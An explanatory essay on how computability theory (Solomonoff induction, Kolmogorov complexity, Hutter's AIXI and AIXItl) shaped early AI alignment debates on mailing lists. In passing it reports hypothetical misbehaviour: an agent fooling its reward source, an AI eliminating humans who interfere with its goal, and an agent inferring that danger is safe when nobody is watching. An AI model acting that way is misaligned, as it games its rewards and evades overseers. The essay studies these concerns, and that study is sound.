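# Computability theory in early AI alignment debates, and what survived the rise of deep learning

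## What did early alignment writers take from computability theory?

Computability theory is the mathematical study of which problems a computer program can solve with unlimited time and memory. It dates from the 1930s, before electronic computers, and its best-known results are proofs that some precisely stated questions have no general method of solution. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want, including systems more capable than any person. Around 2000, many of the people who worried about alignment met on internet mailing lists, and much of their technical vocabulary came from computability theory. They took from it a definition of a perfect predictor, which measures the world's complexity by program length in bits, and theorems about what no program can do.

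### The lists and the people on them

The Extropy Institute ran the Extropians list in the 1990s for people who hoped technology would transform human life. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a guide to the archive, names the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Julian Assange as members of the list. Wei Dai, who had come from the Cypherpunks list, and Eliezer Yudkowsky also wrote there.

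In January 1998, a thread on the Extropians mailing list about the "algorithmic complexity of God" turned to the idea that all possible universes exist. In *Re: algorithmic complexity of God*, Dai (1998) doubted that the list was the right place to discuss it. The same day, in *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, Dai (1998) invited people to a new list and asked what would be "a reasonable prior/posterior distribution for the universe that I am in". A prior is the set of probabilities one assigns before seeing any evidence. Most of this section is about the answer that computability theory offers to Dai's question.

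SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", was a mailing list about superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. Its first email went out on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. On 27 July that year, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It was a small charity whose bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), thanked the donors of March and April and mentioned gifts as small as $10. Its cause was "Friendly AI", the early name for AI that reliably benefits people.

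The AGI list, named for artificial general intelligence, had a more technical purpose. According to TIME, Shane Legg came up with the phrase in 2002 and popularised it with Ben Goertzel, a former employer. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. In 2002 and 2003 the list discussed Marcus Hutter's theory of an ideal agent. Legg wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter at a Swiss AI institute and later co-founded DeepMind.

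The same people took part in several of these discussions. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, a critic of the Singularity Institute, posted his *SIAI critique* to both SL4 and the AGI list. In June 2006 he sent one reply to Yudkowsky, *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), to SL4, the AGI list, the successor to the Extropians list and a transhumanist list. Nicholas Hay thanked Hutter, Legg and Yudkowsky in the acknowledgements of a master's thesis on ideal prediction at the University of Auckland.

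### Why theory looked like a sensible start

The AI of the day gave early alignment writers little to experiment on. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. In March 2000 Greg A, an enthusiast who headed a small software company, recommended a commercial voice assistant to SL4 as having a "high-school intern level of secretarial competence". In 2004 no vehicle finished the first American desert race for driverless cars, and a year later five finished. Nobody could have learned from these systems whether a superhuman machine would stay friendly.

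Expectations about how fast machine intelligence would rise also favored a mathematical approach. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, reported that Goertzel, then at the AI company Webmind, imagined a machine whose intelligence would grow slowly inside an ordinary human economy. Yudkowsky thought a very rapid rise more likely, and hoped that Goertzel would at least agree to "overdesign for that scenario". Builders can correct their mistakes as they find them if the rise is slow, but a fast rise requires the design to be right beforehand. Mathematics is the obvious tool for reasoning about a machine that nobody has built.

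The arguments were abstract in any case. In the same message, Yudkowsky repeated Minsky's remark that an AI told to solve the Goldbach conjecture, an old unproven claim about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity to stop people from interfering with the work. Yudkowsky thought this was an elementary version of the problem. The example assumes only that the machine, however it works, has a goal and is extremely good at reaching it. A theory of ideal agents describes that kind of machine.

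Some participants recognized the theory's practical limits early. One contributor to the *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a selection of AGI-list messages on Hutter's site, called general intelligence "an unsolvable problem unless one has infinite computational resources". Legg (2008) conceded in *Machine Super Intelligence* that attempts to scale the theory down had produced no algorithm that mainstream AI had adopted. Legg wrote that the theory's main use so far was as a tool for studying superintelligent machines mathematically.

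### Programs, halting and proof

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary device with an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules that tells the head what to do next. This device, now called a Turing machine, can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following a fixed procedure. That claim, known as the Church–Turing thesis, has no proof, but every serious attempt to define "fixed procedure" has led to the same class of solvable problems. A universal Turing machine takes a description of any other Turing machine as input and then does whatever that machine would do. An ordinary computer is a universal machine except that its memory is finite, so the reader can think of programs running on a computer from here on.

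Some programs finish and some run for ever. The halting problem is to tell which, for every program and every input, and Turing's work showed that no program can do it. Suppose that someone had written such a program, H. Then anyone could use H to write another program, D, which works as follows:

- D receives the text of some program p, and runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
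- If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop.
- If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops at once.

When D runs on its own text, it loops if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because, in a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text, D reverses every entry along the diagonal and so differs from every row. The theorem rules out only a single method that is right about all programs. Many individual cases can still be proved. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops obviously halts.

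Kurt Gödel had used a diagonal argument in 1931 to prove two theorems about formal proof. They apply to any set of axioms that is consistent (it never proves a contradiction), that a program can list, and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. The first incompleteness theorem states that the axioms neither prove nor refute some sentence of arithmetic. The second states that they cannot prove their own consistency. The halting problem helps explain why a result similar to the first theorem must hold. If such a set of axioms proved only truths and settled every sentence of the form "program p halts on input x", a program could search all possible proofs until it found the one that settled the case, and so solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

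Participants on the AGI list had little sympathy for the common view that Gödel's theorems show human minds can see truths that machines cannot. In a reply to Legg there, Yudkowsky guessed that people are poor at recognising Gödel's unprovable sentences, and that a time-limited version of Hutter's ideal agent would do better.

### Complexity as the length of a program

One thousand 9s in a row and a random thousand-digit number take up the same space on paper, but a one-line program prints the first, while a program for the second has to contain the whole number, which comes to about 3,300 bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts:

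K(x) = the smallest length(p) among programs p with U(p) = x

Here U is the universal machine that runs the programs. The measure is named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who began lecturing on it in about 1961. According to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, the American Ray Solomonoff had set out the basic ideas in a report of November 1960. He wanted them for a theory of prediction.

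Most strings are complex by this measure, because short programs are scarce. Fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. So a string that compresses well is unusual, and its pattern is some evidence about where it came from.

No program can compute K. If one could, a programmer could write a search that goes through all strings in order, computes K for each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The search program would be a few thousand bits long, but it would print a string that, by the definition of K, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. Legg traces K's uncomputability to the halting problem. Some very short program may output x after an enormously long run, and in general nobody can tell by watching it whether it will ever finish. One can still find upper limits on K(x), since the combined length of a compressed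 copy of x and the program that unpacks it is always such a limit. More searching may lower the limit, but no general method shows when it equals K(x).

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's theory builds on Bayes' rule, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis given new data. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, an SL4 regular remembers Yudkowsky presenting Bayes as "the secret of the universe or something". Legg illustrates the rule with a coin that has two heads, two tails, or one of each, where each possibility starts with a probability of one third. After four heads in a row, the two-headed coin has a probability of 16/17 and the fair coin 1/17. Averaging the two coins' chances of heads with these weights gives a probability of 33/34 that the next toss is also heads.

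The arithmetic is easy once somebody has supplied the list of hypotheses and their starting probabilities. Statisticians have argued for a long time about where the starting probabilities should come from. Solomonoff's answer was to let the hypotheses be all computer programs, and to let each program's length fix its weight. The universal prior gives a string x the weight

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

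The sum counts each program once and leaves out copies with useless bits added at the end. The weights can be understood as coin-flip probabilities. If a universal machine reads coin flips as its program, M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. In *Universal Semimeasures*, Hay (2007) explains why this should give good predictions. If a sequence has a pattern, some program shorter than the sequence generates it, and coin flips are far more likely to produce a short program than a long one.

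Two programs, one 10 bits long and the other 20, can print the same first fifty bits but differ on the fifty-first. The short program has a weight of 2^(−10), or 1/1,024, and the long one 2^(−20), or 1/1,048,576, so the short one starts with 1,024 times the weight. The first fifty observations don't change that ratio, because both programs predicted them all correctly. If these were the only two programs in the sum, the predictor would put 99.9% on the short program's forecast for bit fifty-one. If that forecast is wrong, the short program's output no longer begins with the observed string, so its weight immediately drops to zero and all later predictions come from the 20-bit program. The predictor therefore favors shorter programs only among those that have matched every observation so far.

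Real data are noisy, and a program that predicts exact bits would soon fail on them. A second form of the prior handles noisy sources by using as hypotheses the probability distributions that a machine can compute or at least approximate from below. Each distribution μ gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. The two forms agree to within a constant factor.

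### How much error to expect

In 1978 Solomonoff proved a theorem that explains much of the theory's appeal. Let the true source of a binary sequence be any computable probability distribution μ. At each step, take the difference between the predictor's probability for the next bit and the true probability, and square it. Then, in the form that Legg gives for the second version of the prior, the expected total of these squared errors over the whole infinite sequence obeys

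total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ) ≈ 0.35 × K(μ)

For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 347. By comparison, a predictor that always assigns 50% when the true sequence follows a fixed rule has a squared error of 0.25 per guess, so it would reach 347 after about 1,400 guesses. Because the bound stays the same however long the sequence continues, the errors have to shrink towards zero.

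The proof uses the fact that the universal prior is a sum in which the true source μ is one of the terms, with weight 2^(−K(μ)). The prior therefore gives any string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. Taking the logarithm of this factor produces the K(μ) term in the bound. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a bound about twice as large because it adds up the errors on both possible symbols.

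The theorem does not limit when the errors occur. *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2003) describes a system that answers algebra questions until its errors are small, then starts getting linguistics questions and does badly for a while. The theorem still holds, because a source that produces both kinds of question and answer has a longer description than one that produces only algebra, and a longer description allows more errors. But an observer inside the experiment cannot look up K(μ), the length of that description, so someone hoping for a safety guarantee cannot tell from a long run of successes how much error the theorem still allows.

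### Which machine?

Everything so far depends on the universal machine U. Each machine has its own programming language, and an object with a short program in one language may need a long program in another. The invariance theorem limits this difference. If a 100-bit interpreter lets a second machine run the first one's programs, an object's complexity is at most 100 bits greater on the second machine than on the first. The error bound then rises by at most 35, which hardly matters over a million observations.

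Over ten observations, the choice of machine matters a great deal. A difference of 100 bits in length is a factor of 2^100 in weight, and a handful of data cannot overturn odds like that. For any string, however complicated, one can build a universal machine on which its complexity is a single bit. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a "philosophical nuisance" that arises only with contrived machines, and they would restrict the theory to "natural" ones, though they admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of natural. Solomonoff was less concerned. He saw the choice of machine as the proper place for researchers to put what they already know, since a predictor learns faster when useful concepts have short names. That is reasonable advice for someone building a predictor. It is less helpful to someone who wants the prior to settle a dispute about something nobody has yet observed, because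 two people with different machines can both follow the theory exactly and still disagree.

### The price of universality

Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, and better engineering cannot fix that. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows why with a diagonal argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor never learns. At each step, the program computes the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and chooses a bit to which it gave 50% or less. A predictor that eventually learns every computable sequence therefore cannot be a program. Solomonoff's predictor can only be approximated from below, with no general way to know how far off the approximation is.

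Hay nevertheless called the theory "an existence proof for systems that predict better than humans". That seems too strong. The mathematics defines a standard that no computable predictor beats by more than a fixed amount, but it doesn't establish whether a physical computer can get close enough to that standard to predict better than people.

Dai had the opposite worry, that the predictor might be too narrow. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) asked readers of everything-list to imagine aliens who sell sealed boxes that they claim solve the halting problem. The universal prior gives zero weight to any universe with uncomputable laws, so the hypothesis that the boxes work keeps zero probability however many tests they pass. Rathmanner and Hutter reply to such worries that every known physical system is computable, and that even in an uncomputable world the universal predictor does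 well wherever some computable predictor does. The second point does not help much with the boxes, because no computable predictor could keep forecasting their answers either.

For the people on SL4, Solomonoff's predictor had a more practical limitation, which was that it forecasts events without affecting them. Legg compares it to someone who tracks the planets, or who follows the stock market with too little money to move it. Yudkowsky and Goertzel were arguing about machines that would act. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) combined Solomonoff's predictor with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions, to define the ideal agent AIXI.

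## What is AIXI, and what did it promise?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts with no knowledge of its world and acts to collect as much reward as possible. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the universal prior. Hutter thought nobody had properly defined the problem of AI, and offered AIXI as a definition. Nobody can run it, because it contains Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor.

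### An agent and its world

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) models the agent and its environment as two programs that take turns. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In chess, the action is a move, the observation is the opponent's reply, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Neither program can read the other's working memory, an assumption that critics took up in 2003. The agent's task is to maximise the sum of its rewards. Only the environment gives rewards because Hutter expected people to act as the environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

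If the agent knew the probability of each response the environment could make to its actions, it could use ordinary decision theory to calculate the expected total reward of every plan and follow the best one. Usually the agent doesn't know these probabilities, and Hutter's central idea was to use the universal prior instead. Every program q that could be the environment gets the weight 2^(−length(q)), as in Solomonoff induction, except that the program receives the agent's actions as input.

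### The formula

For an agent with a lifetime of m cycles, the action in cycle k is

a_k = argmax(a_k) Σ(o_k, r_k) … max(a_m) Σ(o_m, r_m) [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ(q) 2^(−length(q))

where a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and the last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that turn this sequence of actions into this sequence of observations and rewards. The cycles before k have already happened, so only programs that fit the agent's whole history count.
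- The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life, along one possible future.
- The alternating Σ and max signs do the planning. Each Σ averages over what the environment might send back, and each max picks the best action in light of everything received by then.
- The argmax returns the first action of the best plan. The agent takes that action, sees what happens, and calculates everything again.

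Suppose that only two programs fit the agent's history, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to add up to one. Going left earns a reward of 1 under the first program and 0 under the second, while going right earns 0 under the first and 5 under the second. With one cycle left, the expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 for left and 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for right, so the agent goes right even though it will probably get nothing.

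If the agent's lifetime is two cycles, the alternation of Σ and max starts to matter. Going right twice, regardless of the first reward, has an expected total reward of 2.0. But a first reward of 0 shows that the agent is in the first environment, and switching to left in that case raises the expected total to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. Starting with left gives 2.6. AIXI therefore needs no separate rule for when to explore, because it gathers information whenever it expects the gain in later rewards to exceed the reward it gives up.

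Changing a program's length by a single bit can change the decision. If the second program were 6 bits long, the weights would be 8 to 1, and an agent with one cycle left would go left, for an expected reward of 0.89 rather than 0.56.

Hutter regarded the horizon m as the only significant arbitrary choice in the theory. Many later versions have no fixed lifetime and give rewards less weight the further in the future they are.

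### What the lists made of it

On 24 April 2002 Hutter wrote to Dai's everything-list, a list devoted to all possible universes, about a decision maker that "makes optimal decisions in any environment", assuming only that a computable probability distribution generates the environment. Dai objected the next day, in *Re: decision theory papers*, that the agent's real goals are in the part of the environment that hands out rewards, so a clever agent might fool that part. Dai wanted a theory in which the goals belong to the agent and can concern things it will never observe, such as events after its death, but thought this would be very difficult to construct.

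Hutter claimed to have "reduced the AI problem to (mere) computational questions". He showed how prediction, strategic games, optimisation and learning from examples fit the formula as special cases. He also separated the experience an agent needs from the computing time it needs, two requirements that AI researchers usually meet together. For example, given a public key and an encrypted message, AIXI would need very little experience to learn to decrypt, because a short program can find the key's prime factors if it runs for long enough. The code is secure in practice because this takes so long, but the formula doesn't take running time into account.

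People on the AGI list argued about whether that omission was fatal. One message in the *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* called the work "more exciting theoretically than pragmatically". The site doesn't name the writer, but the message uses Goertzel's definition of intelligence. Another participant thought the problem of computing time "isn't as bad as it seems" and guessed that human-level AI built this way would be feasible on silicon.

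### AIXItl

Hutter's answer to the problem of computing time was AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Each candidate program outputs an action and a rating, its estimate of the total reward that will follow. AIXItl cannot simply trust the ratings, since a useless program could print an enormous number. It works as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, it goes through all strings of a fixed length P and keeps those that are valid proofs that some program never overrates itself. A program overrates itself if its rating exceeds the expected reward under the universal prior.
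2. It discards any program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs on the history so far, for up to t steps each. A program that runs out of time gets a rating of 0.
4. It takes the action with the highest rating, and the next cycle begins.

There are about 2^l programs to run, so each cycle takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. Even for programs of 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, 2^l is roughly 10^30. If each program took one second and they ran one after another, a single decision would take almost three trillion times the age of the universe. Checking the proofs beforehand takes on the order of P² × 2^P steps, which Hutter expected to be a much larger number because the proofs are far longer than the programs they are about.

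Hutter proved that AIXItl's rating is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof that it never overrates itself. But a program can act brilliantly and still lose out if it can't justify its actions with a high, provable rating. Some programs may never overrate themselves even though no proof of this exists, as one would expect from Gödel's first theorem. And because AIXItl can change programs at every cycle, a program may have to continue a plan that another one began, which Hutter compared to taking over somebody else's chess game. The AGI-list message attributed to Goertzel raised the practical objection that the "constant factors" in the theorem are the overhead of trying every other program first.

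### A score for intelligence

The same mathematics gave Legg and Hutter a way to define intelligence itself. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply to machines "as well as humans or even dogs", and started from what experts had written about human intelligence. Their informal version is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

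Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) over all computable environments μ

where π is the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that it can expect in environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the two-environment example, leaving the rewards unscaled and using the program lengths for K, an agent that always goes left scores 1/8 × 1 = 0.125 and one that always goes right scores 1/32 × 5 = 0.156. Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, describe the measure as a variant of the ranking of agents in the theory of AIXI. AIXI gets the highest possible score, but only because both definitions maximise the same quantity.

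The score gives little credit for skill in complex environments. An environment that takes 20 more bits to describe counts about a millionth as much, so an agent gains far more from mastering the simplest worlds than from mastering anything like human society. The score is also uncomputable. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) made a preliminary attempt to turn it into a practical test and acknowledged that this was "not straightforward".

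### What Hutter proved

Only part of AIXI's hoped-for optimality was proven. Solomonoff's theorem about prediction carries over, so AIXI's forecasts of what follows its own actions converge to the truth in any computable environment. The theorem doesn't cover actions AIXI never takes. A passive predictor sees the next symbol whatever it forecast, but an agent that always goes left may never find out what was on the right.

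Hutter could prove much less about reward. In the 2007 publication, he wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no other program could learn significantly faster. He also gave two example environments that show why this was hard to prove. In the first, the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 for ever, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 for ever. In the second, the same two actions have the opposite effects. Whatever an agent does first, it ends up in hell in one of the two environments, so no agent can do well in all computable environments.

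In Hutter's other example, only one of a great many actions is rewarded, as with a combination lock. An agent that tries the actions one by one can make on the order of 2^K errors, where K is the complexity of the environment. For a 20-bit environment, that is about a million errors, while Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error in predicting a 20-bit source is about 7.

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy earns at least as much in every environment and more in at least one. He considered this a necessary condition for an optimal agent, and also proved a stronger "balanced" form, which weights gains and losses by the universal prior. For narrower classes of environments, he proved that if some single policy eventually does as well as possible throughout the class, then so does the version of AIXI built for that class.

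Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) described the results more generously in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, writing that AIXI will quickly learn an accurate model of its environment and "proceed to act optimally". Hutter's heaven and hell example shows that this can't be true in general.

### Bad priors

The invariance theorem limits how much a strange choice of universal machine can harm a predictor. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no such theorem can exist for AIXI. Their main construction, the "dogmatic prior", can make AIXI follow almost any rule.

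For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, Leike and Hutter build a universal prior that gives most of its weight to one environment. This environment behaves exactly as the ordinary universal prior predicts while the agent does nothing, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent does anything else. An agent with this prior does nothing to avoid that outcome. It never sees evidence against the threat, because the environment and the ordinary prior make identical predictions as long as the agent does nothing. With a threshold of 0.01, the environment keeps about 99% of the weight forever. Doing anything else then has an expected value of less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so AIXI does nothing whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing.

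Requiring a natural universal machine, as Rathmanner and Hutter wished to do for prediction, might exclude such priors, but the bad machine needn't differ much from the original. With a threshold of 0.01, it can run the original machine's programs with only 7 extra bits. For the original to run the bad machine's programs, the number of extra bits is roughly the length of a program for the policy, and "do nothing" is a very short program. Leike and Hutter conclude that machines like theirs should count as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one.

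The damage to the earlier results is extensive:

- **Intelligence scores depend on the machine.** An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on a Legg–Hutter test that uses another. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score close to the maximum on a suitable test.
- **Pareto optimality is trivial.** Every policy has it. For any policy and any challenger, some environment pays 1 for ever if the agent follows the policy at the point where the two first differ, and 0 for ever if it follows the challenger.
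- **AIXI can fail at simple tasks.** If the dogma is a policy that predicts every third bit correctly, AIXI gets a third of its predictions right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

Leike and Hutter wrote that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain". The theorem about forecasts still holds, as do guarantees for some narrower settings. An agent that cares only about the next reward still predicts sequences well, because it ignores any threat of a future hell. AIXI also does well in a class of environments where no mistake is permanent, if it looks further and further ahead.

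AIXI explores only when its prior leads it to expect more reward from exploring, so a bad prior can go uncorrected. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that explores more, and its average performance approaches the best possible on any universal machine. However, it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Anyone seeking a safe design from the theory therefore had to choose between an agent that might never correct a bad prior and one that deliberately takes risks to do so.

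### Attempts to build something like it

Veness and colleagues had meanwhile built a program that ran on an ordinary workstation by replacing AIXI's two impossible parts with approximations. Their agent replaced the set of all programs with a weighted mixture of models that predict the next bit from up to 96 of the most recent bits, with more weight on simpler models. It also used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones, instead of searching the full tree. The agent sampled between 250 and 25,000 futures per cycle, depending on the task.

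They tested the agent on nine small problems without telling it the rules. On eight of them it came close to the best possible play, with the following amounts of experience and computing time:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1d-maze | Find the rewarded cell among four that look the same | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | Find the cheese, seeing only the nearest walls | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
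| Tiger | Listen, then open the door without the tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended tiger | The same, but sit to listen and stand to open | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4×4 grid | Reach one corner without useful observations | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent who repeats a winning rock | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
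| Kuhn poker | Play three-card poker against an expert strategy | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

The ninth and largest test was a version of Pacman in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. Nobody knows the best strategy for it, so there was no ideal score to compare the agent's with. The agent matched or beat two other learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every test where the researchers compared them.

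Veness and colleagues concluded that the theory of AIXI could inspire practical algorithms. This was a respectable result for 2010, but it is unclear how much of the success belongs to AIXI. AIXI is general because it considers every program, whereas their agent can't represent a pattern that depends on anything further back than its window of recent bits. They also had to make the agent sometimes act randomly because it couldn't look far enough ahead to calculate the value of exploring, which AIXI's formula is supposed to account for.

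The theoretical work has continued. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent called AIQI that has no model of its environment. It predicts the total future reward for each available action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but a small fixed share of its actions are random. Most practical reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, also works without a model of the environment, but every earlier universal agent proven optimal had one.

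Kim and Lee compared a computable version of AIQI with Veness and colleagues' program on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time, mostly because it doesn't search through possible futures. The older program can reach optimal play on these tasks, but only with orders of magnitude more computation.

They also proved that AIQI's expected reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible, which AIXI cannot achieve for margins below a quarter. The proof assumes that the agent's initial hypotheses include the correct prediction of its own future rewards. This is a demanding condition because those rewards depend on what the agent itself will do. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best that anyone could do from its present situation, so an agent already in Hutter's hell, where the best possible reward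 is zero, still satisfies it.

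## Can AIXI reason about a world that contains it?

Hutter's theory treats the agent as separate from the world, but a real machine built this way would be part of the world. People could copy it, unplug it or drop an anvil on it. In 2003 Yudkowsky argued that this difference would make even AIXItl, the computable version, fail at a task an ordinary person could do.

### The 2003 challenge

Yudkowsky told the AGI list that he had a fair, physically runnable test on which AIXItl would earn less reward than a human whose thinking fit within the same limits on program length and time. He scored the test by reward alone so that nobody could dismiss the result as a dispute over what counts as friendly. He was also trying to convince Goertzel, who was building a system called Novamente, that intuition is a poor guide to how an unfamiliar mind will behave. AIXI suited that purpose because its definition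 is complete, whereas the designer of an unfinished system can answer most criticisms by promising to add a feature later.

Legg guessed that the test would involve Gödel's theorem. Perhaps the examiner would present mathematical statements, some of them like Gödel's unprovable sentence, and reward AIXItl for each one it judged correctly. Yudkowsky answered that this would give people no advantage. A consistent set of axioms cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, but it can prove that the sentence is true if the axioms are consistent. People go further and accept the sentence because they trust the axioms, and they trust the axioms only because nobody has yet found a contradiction. AIXItl could learn the same trust from experience. If the examiner punished it for misjudging a Gödel sentence, it would switch to a more complex model of how the examiner marks answers.

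The test Yudkowsky had in mind was a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of oneself. In this game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect without communicating. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets none. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. A person who knows that the opponent is an exact copy facing an identical choice can reason that both will choose alike, so each will get either 3 points or 1 point.

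AIXItl cannot reach that conclusion by reasoning about itself. Its copy needs about t × 2^l steps for each decision, but every program that AIXItl runs has to finish within t steps, so none can simulate the copy to predict its move. The theory also treats the agent's action as a free choice that enters the world from outside. Unless experience has taught it otherwise, AIXItl has no special reason to expect the other player's move to match its own, so both it and its copy defect.

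Yudkowsky thought that an agent should value an action as if it were choosing for every sufficiently similar decision process at once. He called this the "Golden Law". It leads copies of an agent to cooperate, as does what the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had called superrationality. Dai objected that game theorists did not generally accept superrationality, and asked why superhuman minds would adopt it. Yudkowsky replied that Dai had already written down the rule behind it, which was to weight each outcome by its probability given that the agent takes the action. Goertzel at first did not believe that AIXI had any such problem, and said he had no time that week to think hard about it.

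When the argument resurfaced online years later, a critic objected that Yudkowsky was judging minds by a cherry-picked set of games, since recognising a copy doesn't help in some others. That is true, but Yudkowsky had promised only one fair example. It is harder to settle whether his example is fair, because the human plays against a human and AIXItl plays against an AIXItl. They face different opponents, and Hutter's theorem compares programs only within the same world. The challenge therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but it shows that the theorem covers less than one might have hoped.

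Repeating the game helps AIXItl a good deal. If nothing distinguishes the two rooms, the copies' moves match in every round, and "the other player does whatever I do" is a very short program. Suppose an agent gives that hypothesis a 10% chance, gives the other 90% to an opponent who always defects, and has 20 rounds left. Defecting throughout earns 20 points either way. Cooperating once as a test leads to 60 points if the moves match and 19 if they don't, which averages 23.1. The test is therefore worth making, and the copy makes it in the same round. So an agent of this kind could learn to cooperate with its copy without understanding why cooperation works, which it has no chance to do in a single game.

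### Worlds with no room for the agent

The trouble with copies comes from a more general gap in the theory. AIXI considers only computable worlds, but it is itself uncomputable, so any world that contained it would be uncomputable too and would not be among its hypotheses. Solomonoff's theorem guarantees accurate forecasts only if the true source is among the hypotheses, so it does not apply to such a world. AIXItl has the same gap on a smaller scale, because it always needs more computation than its models are allowed.

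The formula also takes a maximum over actions at each later cycle, which amounts to assuming that the agent will still have its memory and choose the best action. Nothing in the formula represents a blow or a power surge that would change how the agent chooses.

Rob Bensinger, a writer who worked for MIRI, developed this criticism in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue with a fictional defender of AIXI named Xia. Xia proposes attaching a scanner that reads AIXItl's transistors and sends the results to its input. Bensinger replies that AIXItl would learn to predict the scanner's readings but still assume that its future actions will follow from an intact memory, so it might drop an anvil on its head to see what happens. He calls such an agent Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter.

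Xia then suggests teaching the agent caution by punishing it a little whenever it approaches something dangerous. Bensinger finds several faults with this. The agent learns what its programmers think is deadly, so it has no reason to fear a threat they would overlook. Small punishments near a cliff edge also don't rule out a large reward at the bottom, and a good Bayesian agent might jump off to find out. The agent can also notice that someone reaches for the punishment button each time, and conclude that the cliff is safe when nobody is watching.

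The later repairs are stranger. Xia would delete every hypothesis in which rewards continue after a sign of imminent death, but someone would have to list in advance every pattern of pixels that a camera might record just before the agent dies. Xia would also start the agent in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed. Bensinger doubts that the designers could control this false belief. It might scare the agent away from other things, or the agent might eventually see through it.

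### Could it learn that it has a body?

Defenders of AIXI replied, with good reason, that people also begin without a theory of their own brains. Many believe in a soul that can outlive the body, and some later change their minds after seeing what drugs and injuries do to the mind. One reader of *The Problem with AIXI* asked why, if the Cartesian barrier is such a serious obstacle, it is so hard to prove that we are not brains in vats operating robots made of meat.

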